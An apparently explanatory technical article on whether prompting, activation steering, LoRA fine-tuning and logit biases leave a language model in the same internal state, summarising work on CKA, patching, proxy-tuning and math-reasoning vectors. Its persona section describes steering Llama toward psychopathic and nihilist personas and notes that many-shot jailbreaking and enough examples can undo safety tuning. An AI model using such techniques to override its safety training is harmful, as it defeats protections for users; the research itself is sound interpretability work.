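# When prompting, activation steering and fine-tuning produce the same internal state in a language model

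## What the four interventions change and how sameness is measured

A large language model is a program that takes in text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The simplest way to change its behavior is to add text to the prompt, such as an instruction or a few worked examples. Activation steering adds a vector to the numbers the model computes as it runs, which requires access to the model's internals. Fine-tuning trains the model further, changing its weights, the numbers that otherwise stay the same from one prompt to the next. A logit bias adds a fixed number to the score of a chosen token just before the model picks its next token, without changing the computation that produced the scores.

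These methods can produce the same replies. *On representation steering* (Wu, 2025) considers a model that has to mention the Golden Gate Bridge in every reply. An instruction, a steering vector or a small trained addition to the weights can each make it do so. A large logit bias on the token "Golden" would at least make the name appear. It may be impossible to tell from the replies alone which method was used. Whether the model is in the same internal state each time is a separate question. It matters in practice because researchers use these methods as substitutes for one another, for instance when they steer a model and then draw conclusions about how it behaves when prompted.

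In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) argue that steering is a form of model adaptation, alongside fine-tuning and prompting. They count any method as adaptation if it changes behaviour systematically and reliably to meet a new requirement, whatever the mechanism. They compare fine-tuning to reshaping a landscape, prompting to changing the starting point on it, and steering to deflecting the path across it. They assess the methods on eight criteria, including reliability, specificity, compute use and how easily a user can undo the change. All eight concern behaviour or convenience, so two methods could score the same on all of them and still leave the model in different internal states. A comparison of those states has to start with what each method does to the model's computation.

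### One token's path through the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the design as a running sum, which makes it fairly easy to see where an outside change enters.

When a language model reads "The bridge is painted", it looks up the token "painted" in a table called the embedding matrix and gets a list of numbers. In GPT-3, the OpenAI model of 2020, the list has 12,288 entries. This list is the token's first hidden state, or activation. Each of the model's layers then adds to these numbers in turn, and researchers call the running total the residual stream.

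Each layer makes two additions. One comes from attention, which carries information between tokens. For token number i, a single attention head (a layer has many) computes

headᵢ = sum over all j ≤ i of aᵢⱼ W xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the current hidden state of token j, W is a matrix of weights, and the aᵢⱼ are positive numbers that add up to one. The model computes the aᵢⱼ from the hidden states, so they differ from text to text. The condition j ≤ i means that a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so "painted" can draw on "bridge" but not the reverse.

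The other addition comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which handles one token at a time. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. Modern models also normalise the hidden state (rescale it to a standard size) before each of these blocks. After the last layer, the hidden state x of "painted" is the sum of its embedding, every attention output and every MLP output.

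The unembedding matrix U then turns this final state x into a score for each token in the vocabulary, z = Ux. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Only differences between scores affect the probabilities, as Ferrando and colleagues note, so adding 5 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. If a question has just two possible answers, the log-odds of one answer (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the other's) equal the difference between the two scores.

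### Where each intervention acts

Prompt text enters at the very beginning and reaches later tokens only through attention. Put "Always mention the Golden Gate Bridge" in front of the example sentence, and "painted" still gets the same embedding as before, leaving aside any information about its position. But the attention sum now has extra terms, one for each token p of the instruction:

headᵢ = sum over p of aᵢₚ W xₚ + sum over j ≤ i of aᵢⱼ W xⱼ

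When a prompt adds an instruction, the attention weights in every head of every layer must still sum to one, so attention to the instruction reduces attention to other tokens. The size of this shift depends on which token is attending, so a prompt affects different tokens differently. It has no effect on tokens that come before it. The model's parameters don't change, and a change in behaviour produced this way is usually called in-context learning.

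A steering vector enters partway up the stack. At a chosen layer, for some or all tokens, the researcher replaces the hidden state h with

h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α is its strength. Both are the same whatever the text is about. The usual recipe for v is the difference of means. The researcher collects pairs of prompts, one showing the wanted behaviour (x⁺) and one showing its opposite (x⁻), records the hidden state at a fixed position in each, and averages the differences over the n pairs:

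v = (1/n) × sum over pairs of [h(x⁺) − h(x⁻)]

A difference-of-means vector equals the average state on the positive prompts minus the average state on the negative ones. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) gives a typical setting, in which the experimenters take the vector from the last token at layer 10 and add it back at the same layer with a strength of 3. Because the vector summarizes how prompts affected the hidden states, we should expect steering and prompting to have something in common.

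Once added, v stays in the running sum, so every later layer works on the shifted states. A shift that is identical for all inputs at layer 10 usually differs between inputs at layer 11, because normalisation divides each state by its own size, which now depends on v as well as on the text, and the nonlinear function in the MLP responds differently to the same shift at different starting points.

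Fine-tuning changes the matrices themselves. Full fine-tuning can alter all of them. The cheaper method in most of the comparisons is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced as a way to adapt models too large to retrain in full. It freezes an original matrix W₀ and learns a correction to it:

W₀x becomes W₀x + BAx

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B is d by r and A is r by k, with r much smaller than d or k. Hu and colleagues also multiply BAx by a constant divided by r, so that they don't have to retune the training when they change r. B starts at zero, so training begins with the model unchanged. On GPT-3, they found that r could be as low as one or two, and using r = 4 on two of the attention matrices shrank the saved file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. After training, an engineer can add BA to W₀, and the running model then no longer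 stores the correction separately.

The difference from steering is clearest when r = 1. B is a single column b, A is a single row a, and the correction is b multiplied by the number a·x. The direction is always b, but the amount depends on the incoming hidden state, and for some tokens it can be zero or negative. A steering vector fixes both the direction and the amount. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) therefore treats an activation update as a rank-1 LoRA update under an extra constraint.

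A logit bias changes a token's score after the model has computed it. For a chosen token w, the score goes from z to z + β, where β is the bias. With two possible answers, this raises the log-odds of w by exactly β. The bias does not change any of the hidden states used to compute that prediction.

### Five standards of sameness

A report that two of these methods do the same thing to a model can mean at least five things. These standards of sameness run roughly from weak to strong, but only full equality of hidden states guarantees the standards below it, and that guarantee has an exception.

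The weakest claim of sameness is that the outputs match on some test set. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) calls this functional similarity and distinguishes it from representational similarity, which concerns hidden states. Two models can agree on every item in an easy test set and still disagree on unusual inputs. They can also agree on everything while computing the answers differently. Inferring a difference is safer. If outputs clearly differ, hidden states must differ at some layer, unless the final output step can explain the gap. A logit bias, for example, produces different outputs from identical hidden states.

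A stronger claim is that both methods shift hidden states in the same direction. Take the average change that a prompt makes to the hidden state at some layer, call it p, and compare it with the steering vector v by cosine similarity:

cos(p, v) = (p·v) / (|p| |v|)

The result is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. Their lengths do not affect it. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random vectors typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude, so a value of 0.3 is far beyond chance. Yet a cosine of 0.3 also means that only 9% of the squared length of p lies along v. Because p is an average, it also does not show how much the effect varies between inputs, and a prompt may move some a long way and others hardly at all.

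Instead of directions, one can compare how the inputs are arranged relative to one another. Run n inputs through the model, record a hidden state for each, and fill an n by n table with the distance between every pair:

Dᵢⱼ = |xᵢ − xⱼ|

A representational dissimilarity matrix is a table of how much a model's internal states differ between each pair of inputs. Two methods can be compared by building a table under each and correlating the tables entry by entry. Neuroscientists devised this approach to compare recordings from different brains, where no neuron in one corresponds to a given neuron in another. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (Cheng and Kriegeskorte, 2026) applies it to prompts. A model sees 1,000 photographs with the question "Are there people?" and again with "How many people?", which gives one table of 499,500 pairs for each question. Both tables can also be compared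 with a third that contains only the differences in the true number of people.

Linear CKA (centred kernel alignment) is a relative of this method that returns a single number between 0 and 1. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for neural networks. Let X hold the hidden states under one method, one row per input, and let Y hold those under the other. Subtract from each column its own mean. Then

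CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) gives a helpful reading of the formula: it is again a cosine, only now between two tables of pairwise similarities. Rotating all the states together, or scaling them all up, leaves it unchanged.

For steering, the subtraction of the mean has an awkward consequence. Suppose Y is X with the same vector v added to every row. The mean of the rows goes up by v too. Subtracting it gives

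(xᵢ + v) − (x̄ + v) = xᵢ − x̄

so the centred versions of X and Y are identical, and CKA at that layer is exactly 1. This holds for any v of any length. Take the last layer and a v so long that it favours "Golden" over every other token. The model will now write "Golden" after every input, and CKA still reports a perfect match. A dissimilarity matrix made from ordinary distances has the same gap, because v cancels in every pair. (One made from the angles between raw hidden states can register the shift.) A CKA of 1 at the steered layer is therefore no evidence that steering was harmless, or that it resembles anything else.

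CKA can also mislead in the opposite way. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what happens when somebody adds the vector to only some of the inputs. As the vector grows longer, CKA between the original and altered states tends to

[ρ / (1 − ρ)] × (|m|² / s) × √D

In this formula ρ is the share of inputs left alone, m is their mean, s is the average squared length of all the states, and D is an estimate of how many dimensions the data really occupy. With invented but not absurd numbers (half the inputs left alone, |m|² at 5% of s, and D = 16), the limit is 1 × 0.05 × 4 = 0.2. A score that low looks like a drastic reorganisation, but the shift has no effect downstream if the next layer's weights are at right angles to the added vector. Davari and colleagues also raised and lowered CKA values at will in trained networks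 with little change in what the networks did. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) reports that CKA also misses changes outside the ten directions along which the states vary most. A CKA score is hard to interpret without knowing what kind of change one is looking for, and CKA cannot detect the most obvious kind of change from steering.

Patching avoids much of this by testing what a hidden state causes. The experimenter runs the model on one input, overwrites a hidden state with one saved from another run, runs the remaining layers, and measures how much the output changes. In the notation of Ferrando and colleagues, this compares f(x) with f(x | do(h = h̃)), where h̃ is the imported state. Prompting and steering, for example, are interchangeable at a given place in the model if replacing either method's hidden state with the other's leaves the output unchanged.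 This test detects a constant shift that affects later layers, without counting differences that have no effect on them.

The test has limits. Cheng and Kriegeskorte point out that putting prompt B's state into a run under prompt A is not the same as running the model under prompt B. They replace the last token's state at one layer, but later layers still draw information from all the tokens of prompt A. A swap may therefore fail more because of the surrounding context than because of the state itself. Ferrando and colleagues add that an imported state can be unlike anything the model normally produces, so its effects may reveal little about how the model ordinarily works. Their concern was with states replaced by zeros or noise, but it could also apply to a strongly steered state. Later components also sometimes compensate for a change, which makes the replaced state look less important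 than it was.

The strictest standard is equality of the hidden states at every token and every layer. When one run has an extra prompt, only the tokens that both runs share can be compared. Equality by this standard guarantees equal outputs as long as the output step is also the same, which again rules out a logit bias. With fine-tuning, two sets of weights might give equal states on every input tested but different states on the next. For steering, the natural question is whether any actual text would produce the steered state in the unmodified model, which would make it a prompt-reachable state. A theorem on exact equality bears on this question.

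### A toy example with two numbers

This made-up example uses a model whose hidden state is two numbers. The model answers a yes-or-no question, and the log-odds of "yes" equal the first number. The second number does not affect this answer. Before any intervention the state is (0, 0), so the log-odds are 0 and the probability of "yes" is 0.50.

Now three people each try to make the model say "yes". The first writes a prompt, which moves the state to (2, 1). The second adds a steering vector, which moves it to (2, 0). The third trains the weights, which moves it to (2, −1). The log-odds of "yes" are 2 in every case, so its probability is 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. But suppose the model then answers a follow-up question, for which the log-odds of "yes" are three times the second number.

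| Intervention | Hidden state | "Yes" to the question | "Yes" to the follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Prompt | (2, 1) | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Steering vector | (2, 0) | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Weight change | (2, −1) | 0.88 | 0.05 |

The three methods are indistinguishable on the original question, but on the follow-up the prompted model nearly always answers "yes" and the fine-tuned one nearly always answers "no". Cosine similarity partly reflects this difference. The steering vector has a cosine of 0.89 with both of the other shifts, while the prompt and the weight change have a cosine of 0.60 with each other. Many people would call 0.60 a fairly good match, yet these two models give opposite answers to the follow-up. CKA would return 1 for all three pairs if each method added its own fixed shift to every input, so it would not distinguish them. The patching result depends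 on what the experimenter records. Putting the steered state (2, 0) into the prompted run leaves the original answer at 0.88 but lowers the follow-up from 0.95 to 0.50.

Hidden states can differ without changing the output in far more ways in a real model than in the toy. Setting normalisation aside, the log-odds between two tokens depend on the final hidden state only along one direction, the difference between those tokens' rows in the unembedding matrix. In a model as wide as GPT-3, that leaves 12,287 other directions in which two states can differ while giving the same log-odds. Many of those differences may have no effect on later computation. If no later computation used the second number in the toy, all three methods would be equivalent in practice, even though their hidden states differed.

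## Changing the output scores without changing the hidden states

A logit bias is the clearest case of the same behaviour without the same internal state, because it does not change the hidden states that produce the answer. If "Yes" and "No" have equal scores and no other answer is likely, adding 3 to the score for "Yes" raises its probability from 0.50 to 0.95. An instruction to answer "Yes" might raise the probability by the same amount, but it would do so by changing the hidden states.

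The bias can still affect later tokens, but only through the token the model picks. If the model picks "Yes", that token becomes part of its input, and its hidden states are then the ones the unmodified model would have if someone had typed the same text. They are therefore all prompt-reachable, however large the bias. The bias also raises the log-odds of "Yes" by 3 whatever the prompt, so finding that the effects of two interventions on the log-odds add up doesn't prove that both changed the hidden states.

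### When steering amounts to a logit bias

Take the last hidden state x, after the final normalisation, and add a steering vector v with strength α. The scores become

U(x + αv) = Ux + αUv

The second term does not depend on x, so it adds a fixed bias to the logit of each token in the vocabulary. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives the same result in a simplified model. If v is a difference of means and α = 1, the bias on a token is its average logit on the positive prompts minus its average logit on the negative ones.

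Most logit biases, however, do not correspond to any vector. Uv is a weighted sum of the columns of U, and U has only as many columns as the hidden state has entries. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 entries in each hidden state and 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary, so steering at this point can change the scores along at most 4,096 of 128,256 dimensions, or about 3%. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck, and *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) describes how it restricts the predictions a model can make. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) allows one extra dimension for log-probabilities, to account for a shift common to every token, and notes that the limit does not restrict which token scores highest. A vector can make "Golden" the most likely next token, but it generally can't raise the score for "Golden" by 5 without changing the other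 128,255 scores. Tokens whose rows in U resemble the row for "Golden" will rise too.

In practice, researchers usually add the vector before the final normalisation, and then the match is no longer exact. Llama and Qwen models divide the state by its root-mean-square size, r(x), and multiply each entry by a fixed weight, which we can absorb into U. With α = 1, the steered scores are

U(x + v) / r(x + v) = [r(x) / r(x + v)] × [Ux / r(x)] + Uv / r(x + v)

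The bias still has a fixed direction, but its strength now depends on the state. The original scores are also multiplied by the factor in the first bracket. Suppose v has length 5 and is at right angles to two states, one of length 10 and the other of length 20. Steering increases their lengths to 11.2 and 20.6. The original scores shrink to 89% for the shorter state and 97% for the longer one, and the bias is 1.8 times as strong for the shorter state as for the longer one.

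Like a logit bias, a vector added to the last layer's output can affect later tokens only through the token the model picks, because no attention head reads that output. If the vector is added at an earlier layer, attention also carries its effect to later tokens.

### Vectors trained to improve mathematics

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) tested how much a vector can do at each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which was pretrained heavily on mathematics, and the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. In each run they froze all the weights and used reinforcement learning to train a single vector, starting from zero, at a single layer. The model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, a program checked the final answers, and training adjusted the vector to make the better solutions more likely. They then averaged accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks. The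 models picked each token at random according to its probability, except in the second row of the table.

| Setting | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| Untrained, always picking the likeliest token | 24.8% | 21.5% |
| Vector at the last layer | 29.4% | 14.7% |
| Vector at the second-to-last layer | 36.9% | 20.1% |
| Best single layer | 40.1% | 24.7% |
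| Vectors at all layers | 42.9% | 25.8% |
| Full fine-tuning | 43.8% | 26.4% |

The last-layer vector closes about half of the gap between the untrained and fully trained models for Qwen, but only a fifth for Llama. A vector at the best single layer closes nearly 90% of the gap for both.

The second row shows that always picking the likeliest token closes two-thirds of the gap for Llama without any training. Like a logit bias, this changes hidden states only through the text. Training therefore probably helps here partly by making the choice of tokens less random. Sinii and colleagues suspect that single vectors fall short of vectors at all layers partly because they can't reduce this randomness enough. When every model picks its likeliest token, the last-layer vector closes about 66% of the gap for Qwen but only about 1% for Llama.

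### The last-layer vector and the first word

For Qwen, the last-layer vector acts mainly as a bias on the first word of the answer. Sinii and colleagues compared the vector with the rows of U and found that the closest match was "To", with a cosine of 0.37. Other forms of "to" were also near the top, along with "So" and "For", as expected if a vector cannot raise one token's score without raising others. In answers to 1,000 problems, the vector increased token probabilities most for "To" at the first position.

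The softmax explains much of why the vector's effect is so concentrated even though the vector is the same at every position. A bias of 3 multiplies a token's odds by about 20, which raises a probability of 10% to 69% but one of 0.001% only to 0.02%. "To" is a natural way to begin a solution ("To find the area...") but an unlikely next word at most points after that.

To test whether the first word caused the improvement, they appended "To" to each prompt and ran the untrained model. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. For Llama the word was "Step", which matched the vector much less closely (a cosine of 0.11). Adding "Step" to the prompt also raised accuracy. When the model always picked its most likely token, adding the word raised accuracy more than the vector did, perhaps because the vector keeps disturbing the scores after the first word.

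A prompt and a logit bias can produce identical hidden states. If a bias acts only on the first generated token and the model produces "To", its hidden states from then on are exactly those of an unbiased model whose prompt ended in "To". They are equal at every token and every layer, which is the strictest standard of sameness.

How much the first word matters depends heavily on the setup. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) tested "To" as the first word on the same Qwen model with a different prompt, and found that it added only 2 to 3 points on the MATH-500 benchmark. Without it, the model already solved 63% of the problems, compared with 38% in the experiment by Sinii and colleagues. Part of the large gain in that experiment may therefore come from correcting a bad start that its prompt encouraged.

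In other models, the opening matters a great deal. When Wang and colleagues made Olmo-3-7B begin its answers with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay", its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%, slightly above the 75% of a version trained by reinforcement learning. In their own training run, reinforcement learning raised the probability of that opening from 0.14 to 0.65. The trained and untrained models' predictions differed most for the first two tokens and mostly agreed after that when both models were given the same text. But none of the openings they tried helped the base version of Llama 3.1 8B much.

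A single token can also have a lasting effect on the hidden states that follow it. Wang and colleagues inserted "Okay" at the start of different paragraphs in Olmo's answers. Inserting it in the first or second paragraph moved the hidden states closer to those the model has when reading worked reasoning from its training data. The change lasted through the next 128 tokens, and accuracy reached about 70%. When they inserted it in later paragraphs, the change soon faded and accuracy fell below that of answers without the insertion.

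### What earlier layers add

A vector added at an earlier layer does more than bias the scores. Sinii and colleagues measured how a vector changed each token's hidden state at later layers, and compared each change with the average over all tokens. For a vector added at Qwen's first layer, the cosine similarity was 0.96 one layer later, fell to 0.31 near the end of the model, and rose to 0.57 at the last layer. Part of the change at the last layer is therefore shared across tokens, but much of it depends on the text.

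The last-layer vector also affects the output differently from earlier vectors, so it is not simply what they turn into on their way through the model. In Qwen, the average output changes from vectors at all the other layers were similar to one another, with cosines of at least 0.75. Their cosine with the change from the last-layer vector was only about 0.21.

The second-to-last layer is the easiest place to see what the extra computation contributes, because the vector passes through just one more block. When Sinii and colleagues added Qwen's vector after that block instead of before it, accuracy fell to roughly the level of the last-layer vector. Adding it between the attention and the MLP kept more than half of the gain. Most of the rest came through one attention head, but the vector did not need to change which tokens that head attended to. Attention weights sum to one, so, leaving normalisation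 aside, a constant s added to every token comes out as another constant:

sum over j of aᵢⱼ W(xⱼ + s) = sum over j of aᵢⱼ W xⱼ + Ws

The head therefore passes a fixed vector to the MLP. A new vector trained at the point between attention and the MLP scored 38.8%, about as well as the original. The MLP responds to this fixed vector differently depending on the text. "To" still became more likely at the start of an answer, but later the model also ranked "calculations" above "solution" in one place and began a Python comment in another. A fixed logit bias would not produce exactly this pattern.

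The evidence is more mixed for vectors made for other purposes. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) examines vectors that make a model call one software tool instead of another. Their average cosine with the output direction of the desired tool's first token was 0.19 in Gemma 3 4B and 0.24 in Qwen 3 4B, against about 0.01 for random directions. That alignment accounts for only about 4% to 6% of a vector's squared length. Yet *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that multiplying a vector by the unembedding matrix and checking how strongly the result favours the target token is a good way to predict which concepts steering can affect. The correlations were 0.86 to 0.91 across five models. Both findings can be true, because a small part of a vector may produce much of its effect on the output.

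Reading a vector from an early layer through the unembedding matrix is risky because later layers may transform the vector before it reaches the scores, as Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) caution in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*. They had earlier found that vectors at all layers come close to full fine-tuning.

### Borrowing scores from a smaller model

A fixed bias can't adapt to the text, but changes to the scores can. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, introduced a method called proxy-tuning, which imitates the fine-tuning of a large model without touching its weights. It needs a small model in two versions, one tuned and one untuned, with the same vocabulary as the large model. All three read the same text, and at every token the method computes

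new scores = large model's scores + (small tuned model's scores − small untuned model's scores)

Proxy-tuning with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and its chat version as the small pair closed 88% of the gap between the untuned 70-billion-parameter model and its chat version, averaged over five measures. The results varied widely across measures. On grade-school arithmetic problems, accuracy rose from 9.6% to 32.0%, about half the way to the chat model's 51.8%. On questions that invite common misconceptions, 92.3% of the proxy-tuned answers were true, compared with 85.8% for the chat model.

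The changes to the scores can be large. When Liu and colleagues used a small model tuned on arithmetic to adjust a large model's scores, the large model put four hash signs before its final answer in over 99.7% of cases. Only the small model had learned this convention. They also applied the method to GPT-3.5, whose weights and hidden states OpenAI did not share. Using only the five highest log-probabilities that OpenAI's interface returned, they raised its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about recent news from 54.2% to 56.5%.

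Later work extended the idea to reasoning. *RAST* (2025) takes the difference in scores from a small model before and after reinforcement learning and adds it to the scores of a larger base model. *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (2025) uses a small model trained to reason at length in much the same way. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes the need for a shared vocabulary by combining predictions byte by byte. In that paper, Llama 3.1 8B guided by a pair of 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models did better than either Llama alone or the small tuned model.

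The scores may not need to be adjusted at every token. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team let the base model Qwen2.5-32B write solutions to competition problems, but took the next token from a version trained by reinforcement learning wherever the two models' predictions differed sharply. For one trained version, replacing about 4% of the tokens, or 38 per answer, raised accuracy from 8% to the trained model's 25%. For a more strongly trained version, which scored 45% on its own, reaching 44% took about 280 replacements per answer, so a better opening word can hardly explain all of that model's improvement.

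All these results concern behaviour. Proxy-tuning adjusts the large model's output scores after the model has computed its hidden states, using small models to determine the adjustment. The large model's own fine-tuned version might reach similar answers through quite different hidden states, and matching scores can't show whether it does. In general, no vector added to the large model's final hidden state could reproduce the adjustment exactly, because the adjustment comes from the small models' unembedding matrices and need not lie in the column space of the large model's unembedding matrix. When the 70-billion-parameter Llama politely declined to continue a list of hateful statements, its hidden states were those of the untuned model processing a refusal that it would rarely have written by itself.

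## Persona questionnaires: examples in the prompt and steering vectors add up

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) uses personality questionnaires to test how examples in a model's prompt combine with steering. It finds that their effects roughly add up when measured in log-odds, so a steering vector can replace a certain number of examples.

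Their explanation comes from Bayesian statistics, which describes how probabilities should change as evidence comes in. In their account, a model assigns a probability, which they call its belief, to each "latent concept" that might lie behind a text, such as a particular personality. Examples in the prompt are evidence for the concept, while a steering vector changes its prior probability, the probability before any evidence.

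### The questionnaires

The main experiments used the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and five personas that its training discourages. Three are the "dark triad" of psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism. The other two are a moral nihilist and someone who thinks life has no meaning. Each persona has a dataset of 1,000 statements, and the model has to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether it would say each one. The persona would answer "Yes" to half of them and "No" to the other half. For example, a psychopathic persona would agree that it will do whatever it takes to get what it wants, but would reject a statement of concern for other people.

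Before the test question, the prompt contained up to 128 other questions from the same dataset, each answered as the persona would. The steering vector was the mean activation on the persona's answers minus the mean activation on the opposite answers. Bigelow and colleagues added it at layer 12 with a strength m between −10 and 10, where a negative m steers away from the persona. For each combination of 25 example counts and 33 strengths, they drew 100 random prompts and averaged the probability of the persona's answer. They repeated the experiment with Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

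### Deriving the formula

Let c be the persona, c′ its absence, and x the examples in the prompt. Bayes' rule gives

log [p(c|x) / p(c′|x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x|c) / p(x|c′)]

The first term on the right is the prior log-odds and the second is the evidence. Bigelow and colleagues assume that the model gives the persona's answer with a probability equal to its belief in the persona, so that probability is p = σ(log-odds), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

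If every example counted equally, the evidence would grow in proportion to N, the number of examples. Earlier studies of long prompts had found diminishing returns that follow a power law, so the formula gives the nth example a weight of A/n^α. (Here α is an exponent, and m is the steering strength.) Adding up the weights gives approximately

A/1^α + A/2^α + … + A/N^α ≈ [A / (1 − α)] × N^(1−α) = γN^(1−α)

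With α = 0.5, for instance, it takes four times as many examples to double the evidence.

The steering term depends on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states. If so, a linear function of the hidden state h gives the log-odds of the persona, w·h + k. Adding the vector v with strength m changes this to

w·(h + mv) + k = (w·h + k) + m(w·v)

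The log-odds rise by a·m, where a = w·v, whatever the hidden state was before. A change that is the same for every prompt has the same form as a change in the prior, which is why Bigelow and colleagues describe steering that way. Writing b for the prior log-odds without steering, the full formula is

log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

The persona's answer becomes the more likely one when the log-odds pass zero. Solving for N gives the number of examples at which this happens:

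N\*(m) = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

This applies while a·m + b is negative. Once it is positive, the persona's answer is already the more likely one without any examples.

The table gives the probability of the persona's answer for the invented values a = 1, b = −4, γ = 0.5 and α = 0.5.

| Steering strength | No examples | 16 examples | 36 examples | 64 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 0 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
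| m = 1 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| m = 2 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 |

The crossover falls from 64 examples to 36 and then to 16 as the steering strength rises from 0 to 1 and then to 2. Different mixtures can produce the same probability, so an observer who sees 0.27 can't tell whether the model had 36 examples and no steering or 16 examples and a strength of 1. Raising the strength from 0 to 2 adds 2 to the log-odds whether the prompt has no examples or 36, but it raises the probability by 10 percentage points in the first case and 46 in the second. Near the crossover, a small change in the number of examples or the steering strength can therefore change the model's behaviour suddenly. This matters for many-shot jailbreaking, in which a long run of examples overcomes a model's safety training.

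### How well the formula fits

For each model and persona, Bigelow and colleagues fitted a, b, γ and α to 725 average probabilities. They left out about three neighbouring steering strengths at a time and predicted the missing values from the rest. For Llama, the predicted probabilities correlated with the actual ones at 0.98, averaged over the five personas, and the predicted crossovers correlated with the observed ones at 0.97. The two correlations were 0.98 and 0.91 for Qwen, and both were 0.97 for Gemma. The formula also worked for Llama 3.1 70B (0.98), which needed only a few examples to adopt a persona. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits that Llama 3.1 8B already tends to show, such as an interest in science.

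These are good fits, but the test was not especially hard, because most of the steering strengths were only 0.1 apart and the data used for fitting already included every number of examples at other strengths.

The formula holds only over a limited range of steering strengths. In Llama it worked between −3 and 3 for the dark triad and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two personas. Outside these ranges, the probability of the persona's answer drifted toward 0.5, even with many examples in the prompt. Steering usually worked at only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect on another model, phi-4-mini-instruct. The vector may have been poor for that model, or the model may not represent these personas along a single direction.

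### Does the fit support the Bayesian explanation?

The formula could be correct even if the Bayesian explanation for it is wrong. It is a logistic curve whose input is a multiple of the steering strength plus a power of the number of examples, and someone might have tried that curve without thinking about priors. The exponent α also comes from earlier measurements rather than from Bayes' rule, which would give equally informative examples equal weight.

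Other evidence on prompting alone is mixed. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) compared a Bayesian curve with three non-Bayesian ones in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*. They tested seven instruction-tuned models on tasks that included three personality questionnaires. All four curves had nearly the same average error, between 0.160 and 0.168, and the researchers concluded that the behaviour is compatible with Bayesian learning but doesn't prove it. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) used a stricter test in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* When a Bayesian learner treats its own predictions as new data, its forecasts can change but should not drift in any direction on average. Language models failed this test, and the researchers rejected the Bayesian hypothesis.

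The S-shaped response to steering doesn't need a Bayesian explanation either. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* derives such a curve for the total probability of a concept's tokens in a simplified model with only a hidden state, an output matrix and a softmax. As steering strength grows in that model, most individual tokens first become more likely and then less likely, which a single yes-or-no probability wouldn't show.

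The terms "prior" and "evidence" are still useful for comparing methods. Arora and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and found that instruction tuning had lowered the prior for harmful behaviour but had not stopped the model from learning it from examples. In the formula above, that would be roughly a lower b with an unchanged evidence term, which would also explain why enough examples can undo the tuning.

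### Could the vector simply favour "Yes"?

A more ordinary explanation for the additive effect is that the vector just makes one answer more likely, as a logit bias would. The balanced questionnaires rule this out. Suppose that the persona's answer has log-odds L on every item and that a bias adds β to the score for "Yes". The log-odds of the persona's answer become L + β on the half of the items where that answer is "Yes", and L − β on the other half. Its average probability is

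½ [σ(L + β) + σ(L − β)]

This equals 0.5 only when L = 0, whatever the value of β, so a bias toward "Yes" can't move the crossover, whereas the real vectors did. If L = −4, even a very large bias would raise the average no higher than 0.5, because the model would give the persona's answer on every item where that answer is "Yes" and on none where it is "No".

The vector must therefore favour "Yes" on some statements and "No" on others. Because the vector is the same each time, the layers after it must combine it with the statement's content. This is a problem for the simplest linear account of why the effects add. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* treats the rest of the model as approximately linear, but on these questionnaires that would make the vector a fixed bias toward one answer. The vector's effect has to depend on the statement but, on average, hardly at all on how many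 examples came before it.

At very large steering strengths, an average of 0.5 could mean that the model is undecided on each item. It could also mean that the model gives the same answer to every item, since that answer would match the persona half the time.

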